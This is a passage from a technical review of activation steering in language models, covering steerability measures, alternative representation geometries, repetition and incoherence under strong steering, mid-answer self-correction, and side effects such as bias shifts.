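Better prompts for the training examples didn't help much either. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions and some with five worked examples. With each kind, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of the test questions, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the cause is how the model represents the behavior, and that a single constant vector is too simple an edit for some behaviors. Braun acknowledges that all the test questions had the same format, which may have favored vectors built from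 that format.

Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations, and they separated the two groups without overlap even for a behavior that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a good direction exists and that the difference in means misses it, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, and with so many more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups.

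Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and to 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖s‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the two groups, added up over all coordinates. For the restaurants it is 25 / (2 + 1), or about 8.3. Unlike d′, it also counts variation that has nothing to do with the vector's direction.

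They computed this ratio for every dataset at every layer and compared it with how well the resulting vector steered the model. They did the same for agreement and for two measures of the overall shape of the activations, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity is higher when fewer random dimensions are needed to separate the groups. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

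| Measure | Correlation with steerability in the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The last two columns pool all the models. The signal-to-noise ratio helps predict both which layer is best for a given behavior and which behavior is easiest at a given layer.

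Part of this correlation could arise because both measures depend on the vector's length. The steerability score measures the effect of adding the vector once without rescaling it, so a longer vector tends to score higher, and the signal-to-noise ratio includes the vector's length. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore tested the ratio's numerator and denominator separately on the persona datasets. The full ratio predicted steerability better than either part alone in five of the six models. This objection applies less to Braun's results for anti-steerable inputs, because a short vector makes an effect smaller but doesn't by itself reverse it.

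To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction and many interfering ones. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the difference in means came to the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of other active directions, and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. The experiment shows how a difference in means can miss a direction that exists, but it doesn't test whether a real behavior has a single direction, because each artificial concept was built with one.

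With contrasting examples in hand, anyone can compute these measures before steering, using very little computation. They are good enough to rank concepts and narrow the choice of layer. Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which accounts for 58% of the variance, so some forecasts will be badly wrong. The measures also describe whole datasets and can't be used to identify the inputs on which a vector will backfire. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, and Bhattarai and Alhanai note that steering a well-separated behavior might have a strong effect but make the model's writing less fluent.

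### Many directions for one concept

The seven kinds of prompt often produced vectors for the same behavior that pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet these vectors worked about equally well on average. Their effects differed much more on individual questions. For some pairs of vectors, one tended to work best on the questions where the other worked worst. This complicates Braun's conclusion, because it means that whether an input is anti-steerable depends partly on the vector and not only on how the model represents the behavior.

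*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that large families of different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behavior, so a vector's success at steering doesn't show that it is the direction the model itself uses to represent the concept.

The two-word model from the beginning of this report shows how that can happen. The output vectors of "great" and "awful" are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the difference between their logits is twice the second coordinate of the activation, and the first coordinate doesn't affect the choice. Adding (0.6, 0.8) therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as adding (−3, 0.8), even though the angle between these two vectors is more than 90 degrees. In a real model, two vectors that have the same effect on one set of test questions could still have different effects on other text.

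Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tests whether steering vectors contain the model's own directions for the concepts they steer. If a vector for apple trees encodes that concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the one for apple trees. Shukla tried this in Gemma 2 2B with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

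It isn't clear how much of this failure is due to the steering vectors. An autoencoder learns to rebuild activations, but a steering vector is the difference between two average activations, which is not itself an activation. For example, the vector can contain a negative amount of a feature, which the autoencoder's ReLU turns into zero. Feature labels are also unreliable, as the ten groups of look-alike features in Anthropic's tests showed. The result is stronger evidence that steering vectors and autoencoder features don't match than that either one is wrong.

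### One direction for several concepts

In the November 2026 note, Hewitt doubts whether some vectors are more natural than others and reports two experiments that reverse the problem. Both use vectors trained by gradient descent.

One experiment produced a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, and only for that task. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. According to the hypothesis, a larger step along a direction should give more of the same concept, but here it gives a different one.

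In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. This contradicts the claim that adding vectors combines the concepts they represent.

A few neurons are enough to show that such behavior is possible in principle. Let x be the amount of a vector added to the stream, and let three neurons together contribute

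ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

to some behavior. The total is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is zero again from x = 3 onward. Three more neurons with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 could do the same for a second behavior. Adding the vector with a strength of 2 would then produce only the first behavior, and a strength of 4 only the second.

Sums can fail in the same way. Let a and b be the amounts of two perpendicular vectors v₁ and v₂, and let each of three tasks depend on one neuron.

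| Added to the stream | Task 1: ReLU(a − b) | Task 2: ReLU(b − a) | Task 3: ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These vectors may be unnatural, because gradient descent searched a space with thousands of dimensions for vectors with these odd properties. Finding some doesn't show that the model uses them when it reads ordinary text, or that a difference-in-means vector would behave the same way.

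Hewitt replies that an average over a high-dimensional space is also odd, and that trained vectors steer better than differences in means and degrade the text less. Hewitt argues that if naturalness matters, those who appeal to it should define it and show that their definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

Both sides are partly right, because they are arguing about different claims. The experiments show that a direction that steers well may not keep its meaning at other strengths or in combination with other vectors. They don't refute the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, and Hewitt doesn't say they do. The experiments used the same kind of trained vectors that came closest to matching prompting on AxBench. People who use such vectors should therefore test each one at the strength and in the combination they intend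 to use, instead of extrapolating from its effect at a lower strength.

### Using several vectors at once

Even if concepts are directions, adding two steering vectors can go wrong when they overlap. Let v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (1, 0), both of length 1, with a dot product of 0.6. Adding 2v₁ + 2v₂ is meant to raise the amount along each direction by 2. But v₂ also moves the activation along v₁, and the amount there rises by 2 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. The same happens along v₂. To get a rise of exactly 2 along both, the strengths c₁ and c₂ must satisfy

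c₁ + 0.6c₂ = 2

0.6c₁ + c₂ = 2

which gives 1.25 for each.

This simple correction assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly. In the three-neuron example, the vectors don't overlap, so there is nothing to correct, yet their sum still has an unrelated effect. Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), who found it difficult to steer for several concepts at once, though both also offer techniques that help. The combined vectors for the Big Five personality traits show that steering for several concepts can succeed. It is hard to know in advance whether a given pair of vectors will combine successfully.

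### Other shapes for a concept

If a single line is the wrong shape for some concepts, researchers need to know what shape would fit them better.

The best-established alternative to a single direction is a circle. Hewitt cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Both steps move one day forward, but they point in very different directions. The seven steps around the ring add up to zero, so a difference in means for "one day later" would also be zero.

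The same step also doesn't work for every day. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday, so the step moves Thursday backward. A rotation by 360/7, or about 51 degrees, moves every day forward by one.

This clearly shows how a structured concept can produce anti-steerable inputs. But a fixed direction can still pick out any one day, and Hewitt takes the finding mainly to show that naturally cyclic concepts have cyclic representations. There is no obvious reason for conscientiousness or an interest in science to be cyclic, so circles probably don't explain most of the failures that Tan and colleagues found.

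Conceptors replace the line with a region shaped like a stretched ball. Starting from activations h on N examples of a concept, one computes

R = (1/N) Σ hhᵀ and C = R(R + I/a²)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and a sets how selective the result is. To steer, one multiplies an activation by C and possibly rescales the result. Along each main axis of the examples, C multiplies the activation by r/(r + 1/a²), where r is the average squared size of the examples along that axis. With a = 1, an axis with r = 9 keeps 90% of its value and one with r = 0.25 keeps 20%. The edit thus preserves what is typical of the concept and shrinks the rest, by amounts that depend on the input. Joris Postmus and Steven Abreu reported in 2024 that conceptors steered better than added vectors on several tasks.

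For a model with 4,096 coordinates, C has nearly 17 million entries, too many to estimate well from a few hundred examples. Braun describes a trade-off between a constant vector, which may be too simple to fit the concept, and a more flexible edit, which may fit accidents of the examples and fail on new inputs. Braun is also unsure whether agreement and d′ would predict the success of edits that multiply activations by a matrix.

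Another approach keeps the direction but separates an activation's angle from its length. Because of normalization, steering affects the next block mainly through how far it turns the activation. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (30, 10) point the same way, but adding 2v, with v = (0.6, 0.8), turns the shorter one by 13 degrees and the longer one by only 2. Rotating every activation by the same angle while keeping its length would have the same effect on both.

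This approach predicts that a fixed vector will have effects of different sizes on different inputs. It doesn't by itself predict reversals, because adding a positive amount of v always turns an activation toward v. Braun's data suggest that distance isn't the main problem, since the individual difference vectors varied in length about as much, relative to their average, for steerable behaviors as for unsteerable ones. Still, adjusting the steering strength can help, as Wang and colleagues showed with the sensing vector they trained for Qwen.

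*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tries to explain why inputs respond differently to the same steering vector. It describes a concept by a central axis, a plane perpendicular to that axis, and "sensitive sectors". The axis corresponds to the single direction of the linear hypothesis. The plane and sectors let the response depend on where an input lies around the axis. Under this hypothesis, some of the variation is predictable and some is fundamentally uncertain. Much of it would come from the geometry of the model's representations, so even a perfect steering vector would not remove it all.

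That fits Braun's finding that none of the seven kinds of training prompt removed the anti-steerable inputs. The large gains from trained vectors on AxBench are also consistent with it, because those scores are averages and could rise while many inputs still moved the wrong way. A stricter test would use an input's position around the axis to predict, before steering, whether the vector will move it the wrong way. The paper leaves it to future work to build such input-specific geometry into steering methods.

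## Wrong, off-topic and incoherent answers

An answer can be readable even when steering has moved the input in the wrong direction. Other failures are visible in the text, and the type of failure suggests whether the edit was too weak, too strong or in the wrong place.

Most of the examples in the table below come from three projects. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) steered models toward subjects unrelated to the question. The Neuron Persona Library pushed the neurons of Qwen3-8B one at a time and asked the model who it was. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) steered models toward the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. The examples about insults and China come from experiments by Turner and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues.

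| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| No change | With a vector made from "Love" minus a blank prompt, the model goes on insulting the reader |
| False but fluent answer | With its features for China removed, Gemma 2 2B's most likely answer for the capital of China is Madrid |
| Concept forced into an unrelated reply | Asked how to calculate a probability, Llama-3.3-70B writes about standing, sitting and lying down |
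| Changed identity or language | Asked who it is, Qwen3-8B replies that it is a smallpox virus |
| Repetition | Asked for the story of Cinderella, Llama-2-7B-chat soon writes only "okay" and "ok", over and over |
| Scrambled text | Asked for the same story, Pythia-6.9B writes "Question", 171 line breaks, "yes" and "no" |

When steering changes the language of a model's output, the output usually has other problems too. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), words from other languages often appeared in the text when steering made a model incoherent. *Selective Steering* (2026) scored how consistently models kept to one language, with 1 as the best score. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.76 under an earlier method that rotates activations.

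False but fluent answers are the easiest to miss. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), an answer steered hard toward an instruction about tense passed the automatic check even though its meaning was distorted. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) also steered for tense and aspect, which sometimes changed the whole topic of the sentence, and none of its four main measures detected this. In a separate comparison, steered and unsteered outputs had an average similarity of 0.56 when the model could write any sentence, and 0.69 to 0.77 when examples in the prompt constrained it.

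### Too little strength or too much

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses a language model to classify failed answers as under-steered or over-steered. If the target is a reply with emojis, a reply full of emojis that ignores the question counts as over-steered, although counting emojis alone would give it a top score. An empty reply also counts as over-steered.

An unchanged answer suggests that the strength was too low, but there are other possible causes. The model may already have been behaving as intended. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, set aside inputs on which the unsteered model already gave the intended answer a probability of at least 99%, because steering could barely raise it further. The layer may also be a poor choice. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), between 10%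 and 27% of failures came from layers where small disturbances had large, erratic effects but steering barely affected the target. Increasing the strength seems unlikely to help at such layers. Finally, a vector may be unable to produce some targets, such as a reply with exactly three bullet points.

The steering strength at which text breaks down also depends on whether the vector amplifies or suppresses a trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B, coherence collapsed at lower strengths and more steeply when the vector amplified a character trait than when it suppressed one. Perplexity did not fully reflect this difference.

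Perplexity can improve as text gets worse. With strong emotion vectors, Gemma 3 models repeated the same few tokens, which a second language model could predict very easily. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) therefore checks for several signs of gibberish: repeated phrases, corrupted characters, a collapse in the probability of the chosen tokens, and a sudden jump in how far the predictions have moved from the original model's. Gibberish typically begins at that jump, while the measured effect on the target is still rising. The same protocol starts with an edit that should change nothing, so that any change in the output can be traced to the code rather than the vector.

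In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering worked about as well as prompting for personality traits, but badly for precise formatting and for imitating public figures, which requires facts.

### Why strong steering ends in repetition

If the edit comes after the last layer, repetition follows from the way the model computes its logits. Let h be the final state of the residual stream, v the steering vector, and N the last normalization. N discards length, so N(h + αv) doesn't change if we divide its input by α:

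N(h + αv) = N(h/α + v)

As α grows, h/α shrinks to nothing. The logit of a token with output vector u therefore approaches

u · N(v)

which no longer contains h. Everything the model had computed from the prompt and from its answer so far was in h, so it now assigns the same probabilities at every step. If it always picks the most likely token, it writes that token forever.

The two-word vocabulary shows how soon this can happen. The output vectors are (1, 1) for "great" and (1, −1) for "awful", and v is (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the probability of "great" in a context that favors it and in one that favors "awful". Without steering, the first context gives 71% instead of the earlier table's 88% because we now include RMSNorm.

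| Steering strength | h = (3, 1) | h = (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 17% |
| 2 | 82% | 43% |
| 5 | 86% | 71% |
| 20 | 89% | 87% |
| 200 | 90% | 90% |

In the second context, "great" overtakes "awful" at a strength of 2.5. Above that strength, a model that picks the likelier word writes "great" in both contexts. At a strength of 20, the word probabilities hardly differ between the two contexts.

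Both probabilities level off at about 91% because normalization stops the logits from growing. A model that samples its words would still write "awful" about one time in eleven, regardless of the surrounding text. With a real vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, the fixed distribution may spread over many words, and sampling from it would produce scrambled text. The same limit can therefore lead to repetition or scrambled text, depending on how peaked the distribution is and how the model picks words from it.

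Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this limit also holds for a vector added at an earlier layer, provided it is added at every token. If h is now the stream at that layer, the final logit is

u · N(h + αv + R(α))

where R(α) is what the later blocks add. Each block normalizes its input, so R(α) stays bounded while αv keeps growing, and in the end αv wins.

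This is only a rough guide for earlier layers, because people rarely use such extreme strengths. At ordinary strengths, R(α) can matter as much as αv and point in a different direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that the shift from an early-layer vector spread out as it passed through the model and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors that worked at later layers. A vector at the last layer simply promoted opening tokens such as "To" and "Step". So comparing v with the output vectors isn't enough to predict which word will repeat after an early edit.

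Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested steering on eleven models. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens mostly fitted the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. As the strength increased to 200, the probability of most of these tokens rose to a peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. For some layers and concepts, a dash or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated into punctuation.

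Their theory, which uses a much simplified model, predicts that words unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than words that belong to it. That leaves a range in which the concept is prominent but a few tokens don't yet dominate the output. They suggest finding the strength at which clear breakdown begins, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the model's loss within a set limit.

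The theory also predicts that, at small strengths, the loss on ordinary text rises with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength should quadruple the increase. At high strengths, the loss should level off because the model's predictions no longer depend on the text. Their measurements fit both predictions. They conclude that steering always hurts overall performance, but the proof assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Real models can be exceptions, since the weddings vector in GPT-2 XL slightly improved predictions even on unrelated sentences.

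Some models loop even without an edit. In the aphasia study, GPT-2 XL and most of the Pythia models did so when they always picked the most likely token, so the researchers penalized tokens that had already occurred. McKenzie and colleagues also used a repetition penalty. Experiments with such a penalty will show less repetition than the same edits would cause without it.

### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

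In the Neuron Persona Library, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 3.9% of 884,736 replies, and another 35,074 replies (4.0%) were off topic. The smallpox virus appeared when the library's makers increased the activation of neuron 271 in layer 7.

These figures leave out most of the incoherent text because the library's makers retried each incoherent reply at lower strength, up to three times, and kept the strongest coherent one. They generated 1,891,603 replies, so about a million were retries. Given the limit of three retries per push, at least 38% of the pushes must have produced an incoherent reply at the starting strength. The library's percentages combine results from several strengths, and many of the neurons that gave a clear persona may have produced incoherent replies when pushed harder.

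Strong steering also makes the model sensitive to tiny numerical differences. About a third of replies changed when the only difference was which prompts the computer processed together. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 that were rerun came out the same in every grouping.

The larger limitation is the use of a single prompt, "Who are you?", which calls for a statement of identity. A neuron that adds a medical theme may make the model claim to be a virus in response to this prompt, but only add a medical example to an answer about cooking. The 3.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often such pushes would change the identity a model claims in ordinary use.

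### Impaired speech or scrambled text

Faults are unusually hard to classify when a model is steered toward a language disorder, because the intended output is itself abnormal. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop small grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but substitute wrong words and say little of substance. Similar errors in a steered model's output might be the intended effect, or steering might simply have made the output incoherent.

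The October 2026 study derived its vectors from transcribed recordings of people with and without aphasia retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers gave each model the transcripts as if they were its own answers and took the difference in mean activations between the two groups. They tried eight layers and eight strengths, and used a classifier trained on the transcripts to find the smallest strength that produced the target type of speech. Two experts then labeled seven older models' answers to seven prompts. One label, "model scrambles", covered machine faults such as loops and stray brackets.

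At least one expert recognized the target type in 52 of the 90 answers steered toward Broca's aphasia and in 53 of the 91 steered toward Wernicke's. But at least one expert called 37 of the Broca answers scrambled, compared with 15 of the Wernicke answers. Some answers count as both recognized and scrambled because the experts disagreed about them. Across the whole set, one expert called 50 answers scrambled and the other only 24.

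The automatic judges did much worse. Of the 52 answers that either expert called scrambled, the classifier caught 16 and a large language model only 2. The search for settings made this worse. The classifier labeled as successes all 14 Broca answers that it had used to choose the layer and strength, but the experts called 9 of them scrambled, including the Cinderella story that turned into "okay". A search that maximizes an automatic score tends to find outputs that score higher than they should, so someone has to read the answers.

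The researchers also ablated sets of attention heads, chosen so that the classifier would label the output aphasic. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and in the other 12 the text was scrambled. Restoring a single head in a working set usually ended the aphasic speech, but the classifier labeled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled and 13% as normal.

Removing the aphasia direction from the damaged models didn't repair them either. It ended the target speech in 53 of the 54 cases, but the classifier labeled 52 of those answers scrambled. Removing a random direction ended the target speech in 50 or 51 cases. Almost any further disturbance had this effect, so the symptom's disappearance was no evidence that the direction had caused it.

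### Recovery partway through an answer

Sometimes a model goes off topic under steering, writes that it made a mistake, and returns to the question while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while adding a feature for body positions to every token. The model began to discuss standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability. A judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

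In one experiment, five models answered 38 "explain how" questions while being steered toward unrelated features. The steering strength was set for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024, started again in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering led to repetition.

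Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model correct itself, even if it doesn't detect the edit. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones.

Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. In 447 recoveries, they scored what the model wrote under steering after different beginnings.

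| Text before the scored part | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An unsteered, on-topic beginning of the same length | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

About half of the improvement comes from having relevant text to continue from. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from internal processes that counteract the steering. Selection may also contribute, since the sample includes only answers that had improved.

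There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between matching and mismatched question-answer pairs. Setting them to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not reduce recoveries. Some of the 26 seem to track the structure of a conversation more than its relevance, so the set doesn't respond only to off-topic text.

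Prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting had a much larger effect, raising restarts to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction produced more restarts but did not make each one more likely to succeed. Recovery is unwelcome when the user wanted the steering, because the model may undo part of it.

### Preserving length and rotating

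The obvious remedy for a vector that swamps the residual stream is to keep the stream at its original length. One can rescale the activation after adding the vector, or rotate it toward the steering direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared six ways of steering, three of which keep the original length, on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They write the steered activation as

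βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) w)

where r is the original length, s is the steering direction, and w is the direction of everything in the activation that is perpendicular to s. Both s and w have length 1. The number γ sets the angle to s, and β sets the new length as a multiple of the old one.

Suppose an activation has length 10 and no component along s. Rotating it to γ = 0.7 without changing its length gives it 7 along s and reduces the original content from 10 to 7.1. Ordinary addition reaches the same angle by adding 9.8 along s, which keeps all 10 of the original content but increases the length to 14.

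At this angle, keeping the activation's length fixed worked badly. Letting it grow by 20% cut perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by no more than about 2.5 points. The 20% increase was the largest tested, so the best length may be greater. Rescaling the activation after adding a steering vector in the ordinary way made little difference.

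Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. But the next block normalizes its input, so it works with the same values at either length. The benefit must arise when later blocks add their outputs to the stream, because those outputs change a longer vector's direction less.

Rotation also requires a choice of plane. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that rotating all activations in one fixed plane gave lower and steadier perplexity than using a separate plane for each activation, which often produced gibberish. *Selective Steering* keeps each activation's length fixed and edits only selected layers. Compared with the earlier rotation method, it reduced a repetition score from 0.46 to 0.05 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 0.82 to 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B, and raised Qwen2.5-3B's language consistency from 0.76 to 1. Because it makes both changes at once, these figures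 don't show how much of the gain comes from preserving length.

### Steering fewer tokens

Repetition sets in when the vector dominates at every step, so another remedy is to leave most tokens unsteered. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random share of tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose steadily with that share. The best steering strength tended to be higher when fewer tokens were steered, which offsets some of the benefit.

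Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, add the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. In four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with a smaller loss of accuracy on exam and mathematics questions. One task was to give the final answer to a mathematics problem in plain text instead of in a box. Steering at the start still influenced the answer's format after a long stretch of unsteered reasoning.

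Steering only a few tokens gives up some control. Steering one token generally preserved the most accuracy, steering five had a stronger effect, and steering every token had the strongest effect in several settings. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, so brief steering was most useful when the instruction conflicted with the model's usual behavior.

### Conditions and strengths for each input

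Nelwan and Wicaksono found that incoherence can be concentrated in one trait and one model. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models on yes-or-no questions about six traits, and also asked for a written explanation. In 942 cases, steering raised the perplexity of the explanation by more than 100. Of these, 915 came from a single trait in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Steering three layers produced 30 of them, four layers 261 and five layers 624. An average over all traits would understate the problem for that trait and overstate it for the others.

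Their remedy is to choose how many layers to steer for each input. A small network ranks the layers, and a classifier predicts which answer the steering should favor. The method steers the highest-ranked layer, then the top two, and so on, running a short trial each time. It stops when adding another layer no longer helps, or when the combined probability of "yes" and "no" falls too far, which is a sign that the output is becoming incoherent.

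This stopping rule reduced the average rise in perplexity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 9.4 to 5.6, compared with always steering three layers. It kept nearly all of the steering effect, losing about 14 answers out of 2,400 across both models. Each version of the method that used the rule produced only one severe case. The trial runs require extra computation for every input.

One can also set the steering strength separately for each input. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) does this because a single strength barely changes some texts and makes others degenerate. A first search finds a workable strength, and a second looks for the largest usable one for each text. The second search scores stronger steering higher, but lowers the score if the predictions drift too far from the unsteered model's. Every trial requires generating text, so the method loses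 much of steering's speed advantage.

Newer models still need these remedies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B lost coherence as uniform steering toward honesty or compassion grew stronger. Two more controlled steering methods shifted the activations less.

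## Does an edit change only what it targets?

An edit can change a model in unintended ways even when the model still writes fluent, relevant text. For example, a vector for cheerfulness might also make the model more likely to agree with a user's mistakes, and a test that measures only cheerfulness and fluency would not detect this.

One cause is the overlap between directions that turned "doctor" into something near "nurse" in Braun's example from word vectors.

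A vector can also pick up a second trait from the examples used to build it, because a difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose 80% of the cheerful reviews are informal but only 30% of the flat ones are, and informality adds 4 to an activation along its own direction. The vector then contains (0.8 − 0.3) × 4 = 2 units of informality, even if the directions for informality and cheerfulness are perpendicular.

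Finally, later layers take the edited activations as input, so an edit to one concept can change others. Suppose a later neuron has activation ReLU(a − 3), where a is the amount of cheerfulness in the residual stream, and writes along a direction for flattery. In the first toy example, steering raised the amount along v from 2.6 to 4.6. This raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 1.6, which adds 1.6 units of flattery even though the steering vector contained none.

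Subtracting from the steering vector any part that lies along a protected direction removes the overlap at one layer, but it doesn't control what later layers do. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, who found that perpendicular steering vectors still interfered with each other's behaviors. It also cites Bas and Novak, who found that the similarity between vectors poorly predicted what steering would do. For now, people have to find most side effects by testing for them.

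### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether learned features could control a model more precisely than in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration a few months earlier. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured the model's social bias, its opinions on abortion and immigration, and its accuracy on two knowledge tests.

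Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to accuracy for all 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Even within the range, steering affected more than its target. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%.

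Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a change in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, its completions included both "he" and "she". With the gender bias feature set to 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment about nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it wrote about elementary school teachers instead of the nurse.

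Whether a broad effect is a fault depends on what the user wants, and some of these effects were welcome. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias in all nine categories tested. At a strength of 5, it reduced age bias by 17% without lowering accuracy on the bias questions.

The researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers, so the difference between 10% and 13% means little. The larger gap between 21.6% and 3.9% is harder to attribute to noise. As Arad and colleagues later argued, the texts that activate a feature may be a poor guide to what steering with it does.

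### Three kinds of specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. *General specificity* means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* means it keeps behaviors closely related to the target. *Robust specificity* means it keeps those related behaviors when conditions change. Of the twelve earlier papers on steering methods or benchmarks that the paper lists, eight checked fluency or general abilities, two checked related behaviors at least in part, and none checked them under changed conditions.

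One of the two test tasks was to make a model answer from a passage in its prompt when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship. If the passage says that Duke won that year, the steered model should answer "Duke" when asked who won. It should still answer "Arkansas" if there is no passage, or if the passage says only that Kentucky won in 1996, which is irrelevant to the question.

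Goyal and Daumé tried five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples. Four of the methods add a vector: the difference in means, the weights of a linear classifier, and two kinds of trained vector. The fifth removes a direction after subtracting some of what it shares with a direction for the related behavior. To preserve the models' ability to answer from memory, they also gave the first four methods training examples without a passage, paired with the original answer.

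Here are the results for the difference in means. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Model | Passage contradicts memory | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

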